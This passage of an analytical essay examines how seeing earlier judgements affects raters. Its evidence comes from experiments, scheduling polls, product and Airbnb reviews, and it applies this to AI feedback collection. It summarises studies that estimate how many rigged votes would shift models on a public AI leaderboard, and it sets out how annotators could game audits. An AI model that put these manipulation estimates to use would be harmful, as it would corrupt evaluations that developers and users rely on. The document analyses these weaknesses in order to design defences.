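The three results are compatible because the trials changed different things. The medical reviewers learned scores they had not seen, and the system asked them directly whether they wanted to revise. The conference reviewers could already see one another's opinions, and the organisers changed only who spoke first. The reviewers of the invented paper saw no colleague's score, and the new information showed that their first impression was based on a fault.

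The studies also measure different outcomes. Counting individual changes reveals influence even if upward and downward changes cancel out in the mean. They did cancel out at ICML, so the mean alone would have suggested no effect, despite clear movement among the openers. The mean matters most to a developer who averages the scores. The shrinking spread is a bigger problem for one who uses agreement between raters as a measure of quality, because agreement rises whether or not the scores get more accurate.

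A 2000 study of hospital care by Timothy Hofer and colleagues illustrates this last point. As Stelmakh and colleagues describe it, two reviewers who discussed a case agreed more with each other afterwards, but no more with reviewers from other pairs. If the discussions had generally led people towards the right answer, separate pairs should also have moved closer together. A developer could run the same check by giving some items to several panels that cannot see one another's marks.

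If a rater giving feedback on AI output records her own judgement before seeing earlier marks, as the medical and conference reviewers did, the developer has both scores and can see exactly what changed. If she sees the earlier marks from the start, the developer has only her final score and has to guess how they affected it. None of these three trials showed raters their colleagues' scores from the start, which may well influence them more because they have no view of their own to defend.

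### Annotators who start from someone else's label

Annotators often start from an existing label, because correcting one is usually quicker than writing one. In most such projects the first label comes from a program. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, the 2016 study mentioned earlier, examined annotators who corrected the output of a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. It found that the corrected annotations were clearly biased towards the parser's version and were of lower quality than ones based on human work. They also made parsers look more accurate than they were, because researchers were testing the parsers against answers based partly on the output of similar programs.

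Part of this effect probably carries over to a human colleague's label, because leaving any label alone takes less work than changing it. The voting experiment gives an idea of how strong the effect can be between people. A second voter who abstains after a vote that contradicts her own evidence is in effect letting an earlier label stand. Among second voters in this position, 41% abstained when objecting cost 2 cents, and 69% abstained when it cost 8 cents.

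Voters who kept quiet at the higher price may have been right. An objection produces a tie, which helps only if the third voter breaks it. At 8 cents a vote, third voters broke only 13 of 23 ties. Breaking a tie is worth 10 cents to each member, so an objection was worth less than 6 cents on average but cost 8. Similarly, an annotator who doubts that anyone will follow up her correction may leave a label she thinks is wrong, because changing it takes time and seems unlikely to improve the final data.

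Other parts of the machine result are less likely to carry over to human colleagues. A parser tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake, so an attentive annotator can learn where to look for them, while a colleague's mistakes may be less regular. Annotators also don't need to agree with a parser out of politeness or deference, as they might with a colleague. The medical reviewers changed their scores nearly half the time even though they never met their supposed colleagues, so earlier judgements can evidently have some influence without personal contact, and a named supervisor's mark might have more.

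A human colleague may also have her own aims. If an annotator believes that the first rater exaggerated to move the average, she has a good reason to discount that rating or to exaggerate in the other direction. She has no such reason when the first label comes from a parser, so experiments with machine labels cannot show how people respond to suspected strategy.

People also don't always follow a better-informed colleague. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) asked players at chess tournaments to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their answers after seeing those of a stronger or weaker player. The advice did not narrow the gap between strong and weak players, although good advice could have, partly because weaker players lost more by sticking to their own first evaluation when the advice was good. Their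 behaviour resembles that of the third voters who paid to back their own ball against an equally reliable vote.

Raters who see earlier labels may therefore copy one they should have checked or ignore one they should have learned from. Which error is more common probably depends on whether they commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's. The chess players and medical reviewers did, while the annotators who corrected a parser's output did not.

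### Finding the motive

Hung and Plott could attribute a change in behaviour to incentives because their participants faced the same kind of evidence under each payment rule. The trials with reviewers and the study of parser output changed what people saw, or when they saw it, but not their goals. These studies can show that earlier judgements influence later ones, but not whether a person who moved two points had learned something, felt uncomfortable about standing out, or wanted to finish sooner.

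Participants in the laboratory votes also had no reason to move an average towards a private target, which is the motive assumed in the theory of numerical ratings. The voters in the jar experiment shared a goal, and Hung and Plott paid people for being right or for agreeing. The nearest evidence is Marchese and Montefiori's experiment on the average rule, mentioned earlier, in which participants exaggerated less than theory predicts.

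A direct test would combine the two approaches. A researcher could show raters two earlier marks of 6 for an answer that each of them would otherwise score 3. She would pay some of them for bringing the panel's result close to 3, some for matching the panel and some a flat fee, and tell half of each group that the result will be the mean and the other half that it will be the median. A rater trying to move the result should give a 0 under the mean but has no reason to do so under the median. A rater who is anchored by the earlier marks, or has learned from them, should give much the same mark under both rules. If raters on a flat fee also dropped to 0 only under the mean, that would be good evidence that they cared about the result without being paid to.

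## Observation: open polls, product ratings and two-sided reviews

Websites hold records of millions of people who gave an opinion after seeing other people's. These people often had something at stake, so their behaviour is more natural than in a laboratory. But nobody can check what they really thought, and many chose whether and when to answer. If late answers differ from early ones, the cause may be strategy, influence, or a difference in who answered late.

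### Scheduling polls

On Doodle, a website for scheduling meetings, an organiser lists possible slots and each participant ticks the ones she can attend. In an open poll she sees everyone's earlier answers, a running count for each slot and the current leader in bold (Alrawi and colleagues, 2016). In a hidden poll she sees none of this. If the slot with the most ticks wins, the group is using approval voting.

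Zou, Meir and Parkes (2015), in *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls*, analysed polls that American users created between July and September 2011. They kept those with at least three participants, at least four slots and only yes-or-no answers, which left 345,297 open polls and 7,390 hidden ones. People ticked 53% of the slots in open polls and 39% in hidden ones. Answers in open polls also matched earlier answers more closely than those in hidden polls did.

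Zou and colleagues compared how the eleventh person to answer behaved in open and hidden polls with at least eleven participants. In open polls, this person was more likely to tick slots that most of the first ten had ticked, and also more likely to tick slots that almost none of them had. There was no clear difference for slots with four or five ticks. Zou and colleagues had expected people in open polls to tick popular slots more often and unpopular slots less often, as they would if they were simply following the crowd.

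This could have meant that some people followed the crowd while others with unusual timetables ticked the unpopular slots. To check, Zou and colleagues looked only at people who had ticked a slot that all ten earlier participants had also ticked. The table gives the share of these people who ticked other slots as well.

| Earlier ticks for the slot, out of 10 | Open polls | Hidden polls |
|---|---|---|
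| 0 | 8% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 9% |
| 4 | 44% | 55% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 | 70% | 69% |
| 9 | 76% | 76% |

The same people were therefore ticking both the most popular and the least popular slots. Zou and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted to appear cooperative. Participants in an open poll can see one another's names and answers, even after it closes, and may feel they should tick as many slots as possible. Ticking an inconvenient slot is risky because it might win, but safe if nobody else wants that slot. People may tick a popular but inconvenient slot for another reason, such as wanting as many colleagues as possible to attend.

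Zou and colleagues turned this idea into a rule. A participant ticks all her favourite slots, plus the very popular and very unpopular ones among those she could manage but doesn't like. Simulated open polls using this rule showed the same pattern as the real data. Two other rules did not reproduce it. If people saved effort by not checking their diaries for slots that seemed unlikely to win, they would tick unpopular slots less often in open polls. If they instead ticked every slot they preferred to the current leader, and the leader too if they preferred it to the runner-up, they would tick middling slots more often as well.

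The simulation's success is weak evidence about motives, because its rule already includes the extra ticks for very popular and very unpopular slots. The safety argument also fits poorly with the results for moderately popular slots. Once ten people have ticked one slot, a slot with five ticks has almost no chance of winning, so it should be nearly as safe to tick as an empty one. Yet people ticked such slots less often in open polls than in hidden ones. This may be because visible answers persuade busy people to tick the unanimous slot. The comparison would then include more busy people in open polls, and they would tick fewer of the other slots.

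The first person to answer has nobody to copy in either kind of poll. First participants ticked 20% more slots than average in open polls and 12% more in hidden ones, which works out at about 64% and 44% of all slots. Most of them were probably the organisers, so they may not be typical. Still, much of the gap between open and hidden polls seems to exist before anyone can copy anyone else. That fits a wish to look cooperative, since the first participant in an open poll knows others will see her answer.

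The difference between open and hidden polls could also come from the events themselves. Organisers chose which kind of poll to use, and only about 2% chose a hidden one. Someone arranging a dinner with friends might leave the answers open, while someone booking interviews with strangers might hide them. Zou and colleagues have to assume that the events were similar.

The hidden polls are more useful for ruling out other explanations. Later participants ticked fewer slots than earlier ones, but the decline was about the same in open and hidden polls, so seeing other answers probably wasn't the reason. Busy people may answer late, or diaries may fill up in the meantime. Answers in hidden polls also agreed with earlier ones to some extent, as we would expect if some times suit nearly everyone.

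The data do not include participants' actual availability, so they cannot show which kind of poll was more truthful. If a participant can attend an unpopular slot, ticking it is truthful even if she does so only to look flexible. In a hidden poll, she might misreport strategically by leaving out a slot she could attend, in the hope that a more convenient one will win.

Romero, Reinecke and Robert (2017), in *The Influence of Early Respondents*, studied a larger set of more than 1.3 million Doodle polls. They found that early participants influenced the result more than late ones, as Yaish and colleagues report. According to *Togedule* (2025), which presents a scheduling tool based partly on their findings, early answers can set off a cascade that limits the options for everyone who responds later. A group was more likely to find a time that suited everyone if the poll hid the answers of a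 few of the least available people.

This suggests that a few discouraging answers can put later participants off slots that would have worked. But early answers may also predict later ones without influencing them. If three colleagues are in the same weekly meeting, the first to answer will rule out that hour, and so will the other two.

Responses to scheduling polls also vary with social norms. *Doodle around the world* (Reinecke, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) analysed more than 1.5 million polls from 211 countries and found strong correlations between national culture and scheduling behaviour. Zou and colleagues used only American data because of the paper's finding, which they cite, that participants in more collectivist countries coordinate more in open polls.

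The wish to look cooperative probably matters less in AI feedback than in scheduling polls, where people usually know one another and have to attend the meeting. A rater whose colleagues see only an anonymous score has little reason to impress them, though she may want to impress a supervisor who can see her name.

### Ratings that follow the crowd

A comment that already has good ratings may receive more of them because readers follow the crowd, or because it is a good comment. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated these explanations with an experiment on a social news website. They gave randomly chosen comments a false first vote, up or down, so that vote was unrelated to the comment's quality. A false up-vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average.

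False down-votes had no such lasting effect. Some readers added their own down-votes, but others responded with up-votes. Aral told MIT News that this "correction effect" outweighed the additional negative votes, and that people are more sceptical of negative influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues found the opposite among medical reviewers, who lowered very good scores far more readily than they raised very bad ones. Someone trying to manipulate ratings therefore can't assume that either praise or criticism always spreads more easily.

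The corrections might look like strategic voting. Suppose a reader thinks a comment deserves a score of 0 and sees that it has −1. If she up-votes it to cancel the earlier vote, she is steering the total, like a rater who gives a 0 to pull down an average. But another reader might sincerely like the comment and cast the same vote only because its low score seems unfair.

*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) describes an attempt to separate changes in who votes from changes in how people vote. The website's records let the researchers follow the same users over time. The false votes drew attention to comments and led to more voting, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted different kinds of people. The share of up-votes did change within groups of users. Random assignment also rules out differences in quality as an explanation. The experiment therefore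 gives strong evidence of influence, but it cannot show whether readers learned from the first vote, conformed to it or tried to counteract it.

### Ratings that oppose the crowd

Other ratings move away from the displayed average. Wu and Huberman (2008) examined 16,454 bestselling books on Amazon with at least 20 ratings each in *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization*. A book's twentieth rating averaged 0.4 stars lower than its first. The gap between each new rating and the average the rater had seen also grew over time. This gap would normally shrink if raters came from the same population and rated independently.

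Wu and Huberman argue that because writing a review takes effort, people do it when they can noticeably change the average. Amazon required a written review with each rating, and the reviews averaged about 180 words. Suppose nine reviews average 4.5 stars. A tenth review of 5 stars raises the average to only 4.55, while one of 2 stars lowers it to 4.25. A satisfied reader may therefore not bother, while a disappointed one has more reason to write.

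Wu and Huberman tested the role of effort on IMDb, a film website where users could give a score alone or add a written comment. They compared 50 of the highest-rated recent films with 50 of the lowest-rated. People who wrote comments gave the good films lower scores than the overall average, and gave the bad films higher ones. These differences were highly significant. The evidence for a trend over time was weaker. Scores with comments rose significantly for bad films, but the fall for good films could easily have been due to chance.

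The comparison supports the idea that effort matters but does not prove that people were reacting to the average. People who write comments may be more moderate judges than people who only click. They would then give less extreme scores to both good and bad films even if they saw no earlier ratings.

On Amazon, an author's fans may buy a book first, and less enthusiastic readers may buy it later. Wu and Huberman acknowledge that late reviewers may be a different group from early ones. They also found that readers generally rated positive reviews as more helpful than negative ones, which suggests that most readers did not share the late critics' views.

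Even if their explanation is right, the reviewers may have given honest ratings. A reader who writes because her honest 2 stars will make a difference is strategic about whether to review but truthful about the book. To detect strategic misreporting, researchers would need to know that a reviewer who gave 2 stars privately thought the book deserved 3. For AI feedback, the distinction matters more when users choose whether to rate a chatbot's answer than when raters must judge every item they receive, because those raters can't stay silent when they agree.

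Effort may help to explain why the two websites gave such different results. People could vote with one click on the news website, and many followed the first vote, whereas Amazon reviewers had to write a paragraph, and later reviewers increasingly disagreed with earlier ones. Wu and Huberman also found strong polarisation on Jyte, a website where people agreed or disagreed with claims by clicking once. Voting in the public rankings of AI models also takes little effort, but these websites differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of effort.

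### When early influence lasts

Whether an early rating does lasting damage depends on whom it influences. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, model people who rate an item one after another and see the average so far. Each person's rating is

$$R = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)r,$$

where $r$ is the rating she would give independently, $x$ is the displayed average and $\lambda$ is the weight she gives it. A person with $\lambda = 0$ ignores the average, and one with $\lambda = 1$ copies it.

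Earlier models, including the one in Xie, Zhong and colleagues' *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (2024), suggested that ratings correct themselves if enough people take part. Kontalexi and colleagues show that this is true if how easily people are influenced is unrelated to their own opinions. In that case, a few false early ratings have no permanent effect, even if some people are much easier to influence than others.

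Ratings do not correct themselves if critics and admirers differ in how easily they are influenced. Suppose half of an item's raters would independently give it 8 out of 10 and the other half 4, so the true mean is 6. If everyone gives the displayed average a weight of a quarter, the ratings eventually average 6. But if the admirers ignore it and the critics give it a weight of a half, the average settles at about 6.7. In general, if $\mu$ is the true mean, the long-run average is

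$$\mu - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\lambda,r)}{1-E[\lambda]}.$$

The covariance measures whether people with higher opinions are easier to influence. If they are, the final average is too low, and if critics are easier to influence, it is too high. More ratings do not reduce this error. It can also put two items in the wrong order if raters' opinions or openness to influence differ between the items.

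In these cases the first few ratings still don't affect the final average, but they can if people give the displayed average more weight the further it is from their own view, perhaps because they suspect that their experience was unusual. Suppose half the raters would give an answer 10 and half would give it 0. Each weights the displayed average by its distance from her own view, divided by the largest distance any view could have from that average. If the average is 8, the admirers give it a weight of a quarter and rate the answer 9.5, while the critics give it full weight and rate the answer 8. New ratings then average 8.75 and pull the overall average up further. If the average had started at 2, the same people would have pulled it down. The first raters can therefore determine the final result.

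Kontalexi and colleagues find such split outcomes when opinions are polarised. They also prove that only one long-run average is possible if people give the displayed rating less weight the further it is from their own view. In that case, a manipulator would have to keep adding false ratings to have a lasting effect.

Even when a sequence of ratings would eventually correct itself, a panel of three to five raters is too small for that to happen. For example, suppose the first of three raters gives a 10, and the other two would each give a 6 independently but give the displayed average a weight of one quarter. They give 7 and about 6.6, so the mean is about 7.9, compared with 7.3 if all three had rated independently.

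The model leaves out raters who exaggerate to move the average towards their own view. Kontalexi and colleagues cite studies of real websites in which new ratings sometimes fell as the displayed average rose, and suggest strategic exaggeration as a possible cause. Such exaggeration would be closer to the strategy in the theory of numerical ratings than anything in the Amazon data. But a customer who expected an excellent hotel and found an ordinary one may also give an unusually low score out of disappointment, without thinking about the average.

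### Reviewing someone who will review you

The second reviewer's motive is much clearer when two people review each other, as buyers and sellers did on eBay and guests and hosts do on Airbnb. Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* explains that before 2014 Airbnb published each review as soon as it was submitted. The second reviewer could therefore reward praise or punish criticism.

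Suppose a guest thinks a flat deserves 2 stars out of 5. If she posts that rating first, the host can give her a bad review in return. Holtz and Fradkin point out in *Tit for Tat?* that a bad review can make it harder to use the platform in future. Platforms also use reviews to decide whom to remove. She can avoid the risk by giving 5 stars, by saying nothing or by waiting for the host to write first. The host's power to retaliate can therefore distort the guest's review even if he never uses it.

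Learning is unlikely to explain any link between the two reviews, because they concern different things. A host who reads a guest's complaint about broken heating learns almost nothing about whether that guest left the kitchen clean. However, two bad reviews may both be honest if the stay went badly for both people. A researcher with only the published reviews could not easily distinguish such a stay from retaliation.

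Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, solved this problem with a large experiment on Airbnb. For a control group, Airbnb continued to publish each review immediately. For a treatment group, it hid both reviews until guest and host had both submitted theirs, or until two weeks after the stay. Bad stays should have been about equally common in both groups, so a difference in their reviews must come from the publication rule. Hiding the reviews reduced both retaliation and praise given in return for praise, and ratings fell.

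Hiding reviews should raise some ratings, because the second reviewer can no longer take revenge, and lower others, because people no longer need to praise out of fear or gratitude. Ratings fell overall, so the old rule had probably inflated more reviews than it had made unfairly harsh.

Some of the fall may reflect a change in who wrote reviews, because the new rule also led more people to write them. Fradkin and colleagues attribute the increase to curiosity about the other person's review and the wish to make one's own visible. If the additional reviewers were less satisfied than the usual ones, ratings would fall without anyone becoming more honest. The experiment shows the rule's effect on ratings more clearly than it shows how much each motive contributed.

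Hiding reviews does not remove every reason to misreport. A guest and host who have already argued about the heating can each guess what the other will write and respond to that. *The determinants of online review informativeness* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2017), an earlier working paper, says that the rule eliminated strategic reciprocity, but the 2021 article's claim that the rule reduced retaliation seems safer.

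Research on eBay points to the same problem and a similar remedy. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) concludes that reciprocity distorts both whether people give feedback and what it contains. A 2010 version of the paper combined eBay and laboratory data. In the experiments, changing how feedback passed between traders made information about reputations more accurate, increased trust and made trade more efficient.

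It is less certain that the remedy improved trade on Airbnb. In Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin reports that he and his colleagues could not detect any effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. Guests can also use photographs, prices and older reviews, so modestly better new reviews may change few of their decisions. The reviews may also have become more negative without becoming much more accurate. In another Airbnb experiment described in the same article, incentives for guests produced additional reviews that were more negative than usual but less closely related to quality.

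Raters of AI outputs have no such reason to fear retaliation, because the model does not review them in return. The closest parallel would be a project in which annotators check one another's work and may lose access to tasks if they receive bad reports. An annotator who has just received a harsh report could write one in return, and a colleague who expects this might leave her mistakes unreported. The developer could prevent direct retaliation by releasing both reports at once, or avoid the exchange by never asking two annotators to check each other.

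## Practice: when the conditions for manipulation hold in AI feedback

The theory and the experiments suggest that a later rater gains by misreporting only if five conditions hold together:

- She learns something about earlier judgements, whether from labels, a running total or a conversation.
- She has a stake in the outcome, in her pay or in the work she could save.
- Her report can change the thing she has a stake in.
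- The aggregation rule or the pay rule rewards the misreport.
- The developer is unlikely to notice, or would do little about it.

The rater who gave a 0 after seeing two 6s meets all five conditions if nobody checks her work. The developer could remove the first condition by hiding the 6s from her, or the fourth by taking the median. A rater who can't see earlier ratings may still exaggerate, but she gains no advantage from rating later.

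### Contractors who label separately

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Rankings of that length would give a later rater plenty of room for manipulation if she could see earlier ones. But the paper describes no step in which one rater sees another's ranking. The labelling process it describes consists of a screening test, training, written instructions and a shared chat room for questions.

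The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that OpenAI had not screened agreed 77.3% of the time. Honest raters can evidently disagree about a quarter of the time, so an occasional false label would not stand out.

Developers differ in how much they reward agreement. According to Coyne, OpenAI used a "soft" cut-off that counted against people who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 project did not filter workers by agreement, although it banned a few whose work was very poor. It mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. An applicant to the OpenAI project could therefore gain by guessing the researchers' taste, but a worker on the Anthropic project had much less reason to.

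Agreement can also be too low to serve as a check. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, the researchers agreed with Scale AI's labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where random guessing would give 25%. They noted that this made quality control harder. If a developer can't tell careful labels from careless ones, it is very unlikely to recognise strategic ones.

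More recent datasets, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, mostly have raters work independently. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about 25% of items. If a project that let raters see earlier labels found unanimous agreement far more often on similar material, copying would be one of the first explanations to check.

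Some raters have no earlier judgement to see. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), contractors compared chatbots in conversations that nobody else had judged. Each contractor talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred at each turn.

These are research projects and published datasets, and companies may handle the data for their commercial models differently. Coyne notes that technical reports often omit some or all of the reasons for labelling choices.

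When raters can't see each other's ratings, they are most likely to learn what others think through shared discussion. If a contractor asks about a difficult item in the chat room and a researcher answers, everyone who judges that item later knows what the researcher thinks. OpenAI wanted its contractors to apply the researchers' standards, so following the answer would be truthful. Anthropic wanted the workers' own judgement, but it also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne criticises this for diluting the workers' judgements with the designers'. Either channel can do harm even if no rater is strategic, but a rater who wants to look reliable would have good reason to read it closely.

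### Whether contractors have anything to gain

One argument against worrying about manipulation is that contractors have no stake in the model. Someone who rates answers about tax law for a few weeks may never use the finished system, and she has little influence over it. The dataset for InstructGPT's reward model covered about 33,000 prompts, so if 40 people had shared them equally, each would have ranked answers to about 825, or 2.5%. In the work that Dai and Fleisig cite, 10% of evaluators had to act together. That would be only four people in a team of 40, but they would have to find one another and want the same thing.

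However, raters also have pay and effort at stake. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark that tests how well models follow instructions, recruited annotators from Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Applicants needed an approval rating above 99% and had to answer at least 9 of 10 easy test items correctly. Of the 50 people who took the test, 16 got the work, which paid $16 an hour. With a cut-off like this, one rejected submission in a hundred could shut a worker out of similar jobs, so she has a reason to give the answer she thinks the client expects, even if she doesn't care about the model.

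How much a rater gains by saving effort depends on how the developer pays. Suppose an honest judgement takes three minutes and copying an earlier label takes 30 seconds. At 80 cents per item, an honest rater earns $16 an hour and one who copies earns $96. With a flat hourly wage, copying makes the work easier but earns her nothing extra, unless she has a quota to meet.

Pay and effort are therefore enough to make some contractors misreport, but not in the way most of the theory describes. A rater who wants to keep her job or finish quickly will copy visible labels or guess the expected answer. She has no reason to give a 0 to pull an average down. In ordinary contract work, a developer should worry more about labels that agree too well than about extreme ones. Hiding raters' labels from each other removes the easiest way to produce that agreement.

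The argument that contractors don't care about the model is weakest for contested subjects. A rater who judges answers about abortion or a war may care a lot about what a popular chatbot tells people. But if she works alone and sees no other labels, she is like the raters Kleine Buening and colleagues describe, who misreport without knowing what anyone else has said.

### When a second person reviews the first label

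Earlier labels can't be hidden from a rater whose job is to check them. In a review layer, a second person sees the first label and either approves or corrects it. If her decision is final, she alone determines the result for that item, which removes the usual reason to exaggerate. A reviewer who thinks an answer deserves a 3 can enter a 3, because her score isn't averaged with anyone else's. She would need to enter a different score only to influence the trained model more broadly.

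Saving work is a stronger temptation. Suppose 10% of first labels are wrong, and a proper check takes two minutes and finds 80% of the errors. The developer audits a random 5% of reviewed items and penalises the reviewer for every error she approved. Checking an item then spares her a penalty with probability

$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.004.$$

This is worth two minutes of her time only if the penalty costs her more than 500 minutes' pay, or over eight hours' work. Few developers could impose such a penalty for one mistake.

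Planting errors is much more effective than auditing at random, because most randomly audited items have nothing wrong with them. If the developer puts a known error into 5% of the items, checking spares the reviewer a penalty on 4% of all items, and a penalty of 50 minutes' pay is enough to make checking worthwhile. Planted errors work only if the reviewer cannot tell that they were planted, so they have to resemble the mistakes that first raters make.

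The pay rule can also produce too many corrections. If a developer treats a high number of corrections as evidence of diligence, a reviewer gains by changing labels that were right. Even an honest reviewer may stay too close to the first label, as did the annotators who corrected a parser's output. A developer can measure both problems by asking reviewers to judge a random sample of items before they see the first label. This gives up the time saved by starting from an existing label, but only on the sample.

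### Chatbot users as raters

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to her question and asks which she prefers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are often the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully. The usual checks, such as inserting test items with known answers or asking for the same judgement twice, don't work well because the company cannot choose the questions its users ask.

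Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with models of different strength. Suppose the stronger model gives the better answer to 60% of questions. Careful users should choose its answers about 60% of the time, while users who click at random will choose them 50% of the time. The company can estimate how attentive each user is from her past choices, and then train only on the choices of attentive users.

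Cai and Li designed this filter to catch inattentive users, not strategic ones. It would still remove some crude sabotage, because a user who always chose the worse answer would look inattentive, but it would miss someone who lied only about a subject she cared about. After 100 choices, the difference between a careful user and a random one is about twice the typical variation due to chance, so five false choices would be almost impossible to notice.

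But such a user has little to gain from rating later, because nobody else has judged the two answers she is comparing and she sees no running total. If she wants the chatbot to give her more answers of the kind she likes, choosing honestly will usually help.

### Public rankings of AI models

Voters know more when a website publishes the results while voting continues. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and publishes a ranking. Each visitor writes her own prompt, so she sees no earlier votes on the answers she is comparing, but anyone can see which models are ahead.

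Most visitors probably don't care much who wins, but the companies that build the models do. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leaderboard Hacking* that such rankings influence which models people use, which in turn affects publicity, funding and revenue. They also argue that a Bradley-Terry ranking works much like the Borda count, which awards points by place. In the earlier example with 2, 1 and 0 points, a rater helped her favourite by falsely ranking its closest rival last. A voter who favours one model on a public ranking has the same reason to misreport.

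Three groups of researchers have estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking. Two of their papers are *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025).

| Study | Dishonest votes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | Under 1,000 | A high-ranked model moves one place |
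| Same study | 3,127 | The fifth-placed model rises four places |
| Same study | 381 | The lowest-ranked model tested rises four places |
| *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* | 20,000 | A model rises 4 to 10 places on average, depending on the strategy |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Under 2,000, or 2% of all votes | Many models rise two or three places |
| Same study | Up to 10,000, or about 10% of all votes | The most affected model rises 20 places |

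The estimates differ partly because the studies used different models and assumptions. In all of them, a lone visitor has practically no influence, so her vote alone is not worth falsifying. An organised group could have a real effect, and it could use the published ranking to see how close it was to its goal. Low-ranked models are easier to move than popular ones because they usually have fewer votes.

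Manipulation may be harder than the figures suggest. The site chooses which models to compare, so a group would have to take part in many more comparisons than the number of useful votes it needs. The 20,000-vote test also assumed idealised conditions. All of these results come from simulations and estimates, so they show that a ranking is vulnerable but are not evidence that anyone has rigged it.

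LMArena partly protects against manipulation by filtering out answers in which a model gives its own name, since a voter who doesn't know which model she is judging cannot easily favour one. Fleisig and colleagues found that anonymity was weaker than it appeared, and they suggest defences against each form of manipulation they studied. LMArena's operators have published a response to a different complaint, which concerns how they run the ranking rather than whether voters are honest. Critics said that uneven sampling and private testing before release favoured some companies, and Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of that problem as debated.

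A manipulated ranking does not directly change how a model behaves. But developers may reuse material from a ranking in their own tests, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that prompts chosen to favour one model would then bias those tests too.

### Public votes on an AI system's principles

Members of the public can influence a model more directly if its developer asks them what principles it should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did this with 1,002 American adults, as Huang and colleagues describe. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could then add their own. The researchers report 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person. They turned the most widely accepted statements into a list of principles and trained a model to follow it.

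Participants had a reason to care about the result. Unlike most contractors, they were told in the instructions that many people would use the chatbot, that it might have a significant effect, and that their votes would play a part in decisions at a leading AI company.

Participants saw statements that others had written, but it is less clear what they knew of one another's votes. Organisers using the software, Polis, can choose to show a live summary, either as charts of the votes on a few statements or as a map of the groups of people who think alike, as Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021). Hypha's *Listening at Scale with Polis* (2021) describes a typical page with the map, where a participant sees her own dot move towards one group as she votes. Huang and colleagues describe the interface without saying whether the organisers turned this display on, and Anthropic's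 own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, doesn't say either. The published descriptions therefore don't settle whether collection was visible or hidden.

Even with the votes visible, the selection rule would give participants little reason to lie about a single statement. Polis divided participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement, and a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to pass, which is roughly what it would get if 85% of each group agreed with it. A false "disagree" can only lower the score, so a participant who wants a statement to pass should vote for it.

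To protect minorities, the rule deliberately lets them block statements, but this means a fairly small faction could keep out a popular principle. Even if everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement, it fails when more than about 28% of the smaller group object. The smaller group contained roughly a third of participants, so a tenth of all participants could be enough to block a statement.

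A participant could in theory gain by switching groups, because a vote in the smaller group moves the score nearly twice as much as one in the larger group. She could vote falsely on statements she cared little about until Polis placed her in the smaller group, then vote honestly on the one that mattered to her. The live map would make this much easier. One person would still gain little, because a statement received at most about 140 votes on average and a single vote would move its score by only 0.01 or 0.02.

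A limit on how many statements are kept gives participants another reason to misreport. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, to match the length of Anthropic's existing list. A participant who knew this could oppose a statement she liked to make room for one she liked more. But the researchers chose that number when they processed the votes, and the instructions did not mention a limit.

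Early voters also influence which statements other people see. In the version of Polis that Small and colleagues describe, a new statement with five votes in favour is 36 times as likely to come up next as one with five votes against, other things being equal. This affects how many people vote on a statement rather than what proportion of them agree, so the final score should change much less than the number of votes.

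False votes would be difficult to detect. Anthropic removed participants it considered invalid, but a vote against a statement may be sincere. Coyne argues that agreement with others is the wrong test when raters represent the public, because disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn. A developer who removed unusual voters to stop manipulation would also remove minorities.

### The settings compared

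| Setting | Knows earlier judgements | Has a stake | Can affect what she cares about | Rule rewards a misreport | Likely to escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors labelling separately | Usually not, apart from shared discussion | Pay, future work and effort; sometimes the model | Her own pay, yes; the model, very little | Yes, if pay or access depends on agreement | Yes, if she misreports selectively |
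| Reviewers of a first label | Always | Pay and effort | Yes, especially if her decision is final | Yes, if approving is quicker and pays the same | Yes, unless the developer plants errors |
| Voters in public rankings | The current ranking, but not votes on the same answers | Large for AI companies, small for most visitors | Only with hundreds or thousands of votes | Yes | Uncertain; depends on the site's defences |
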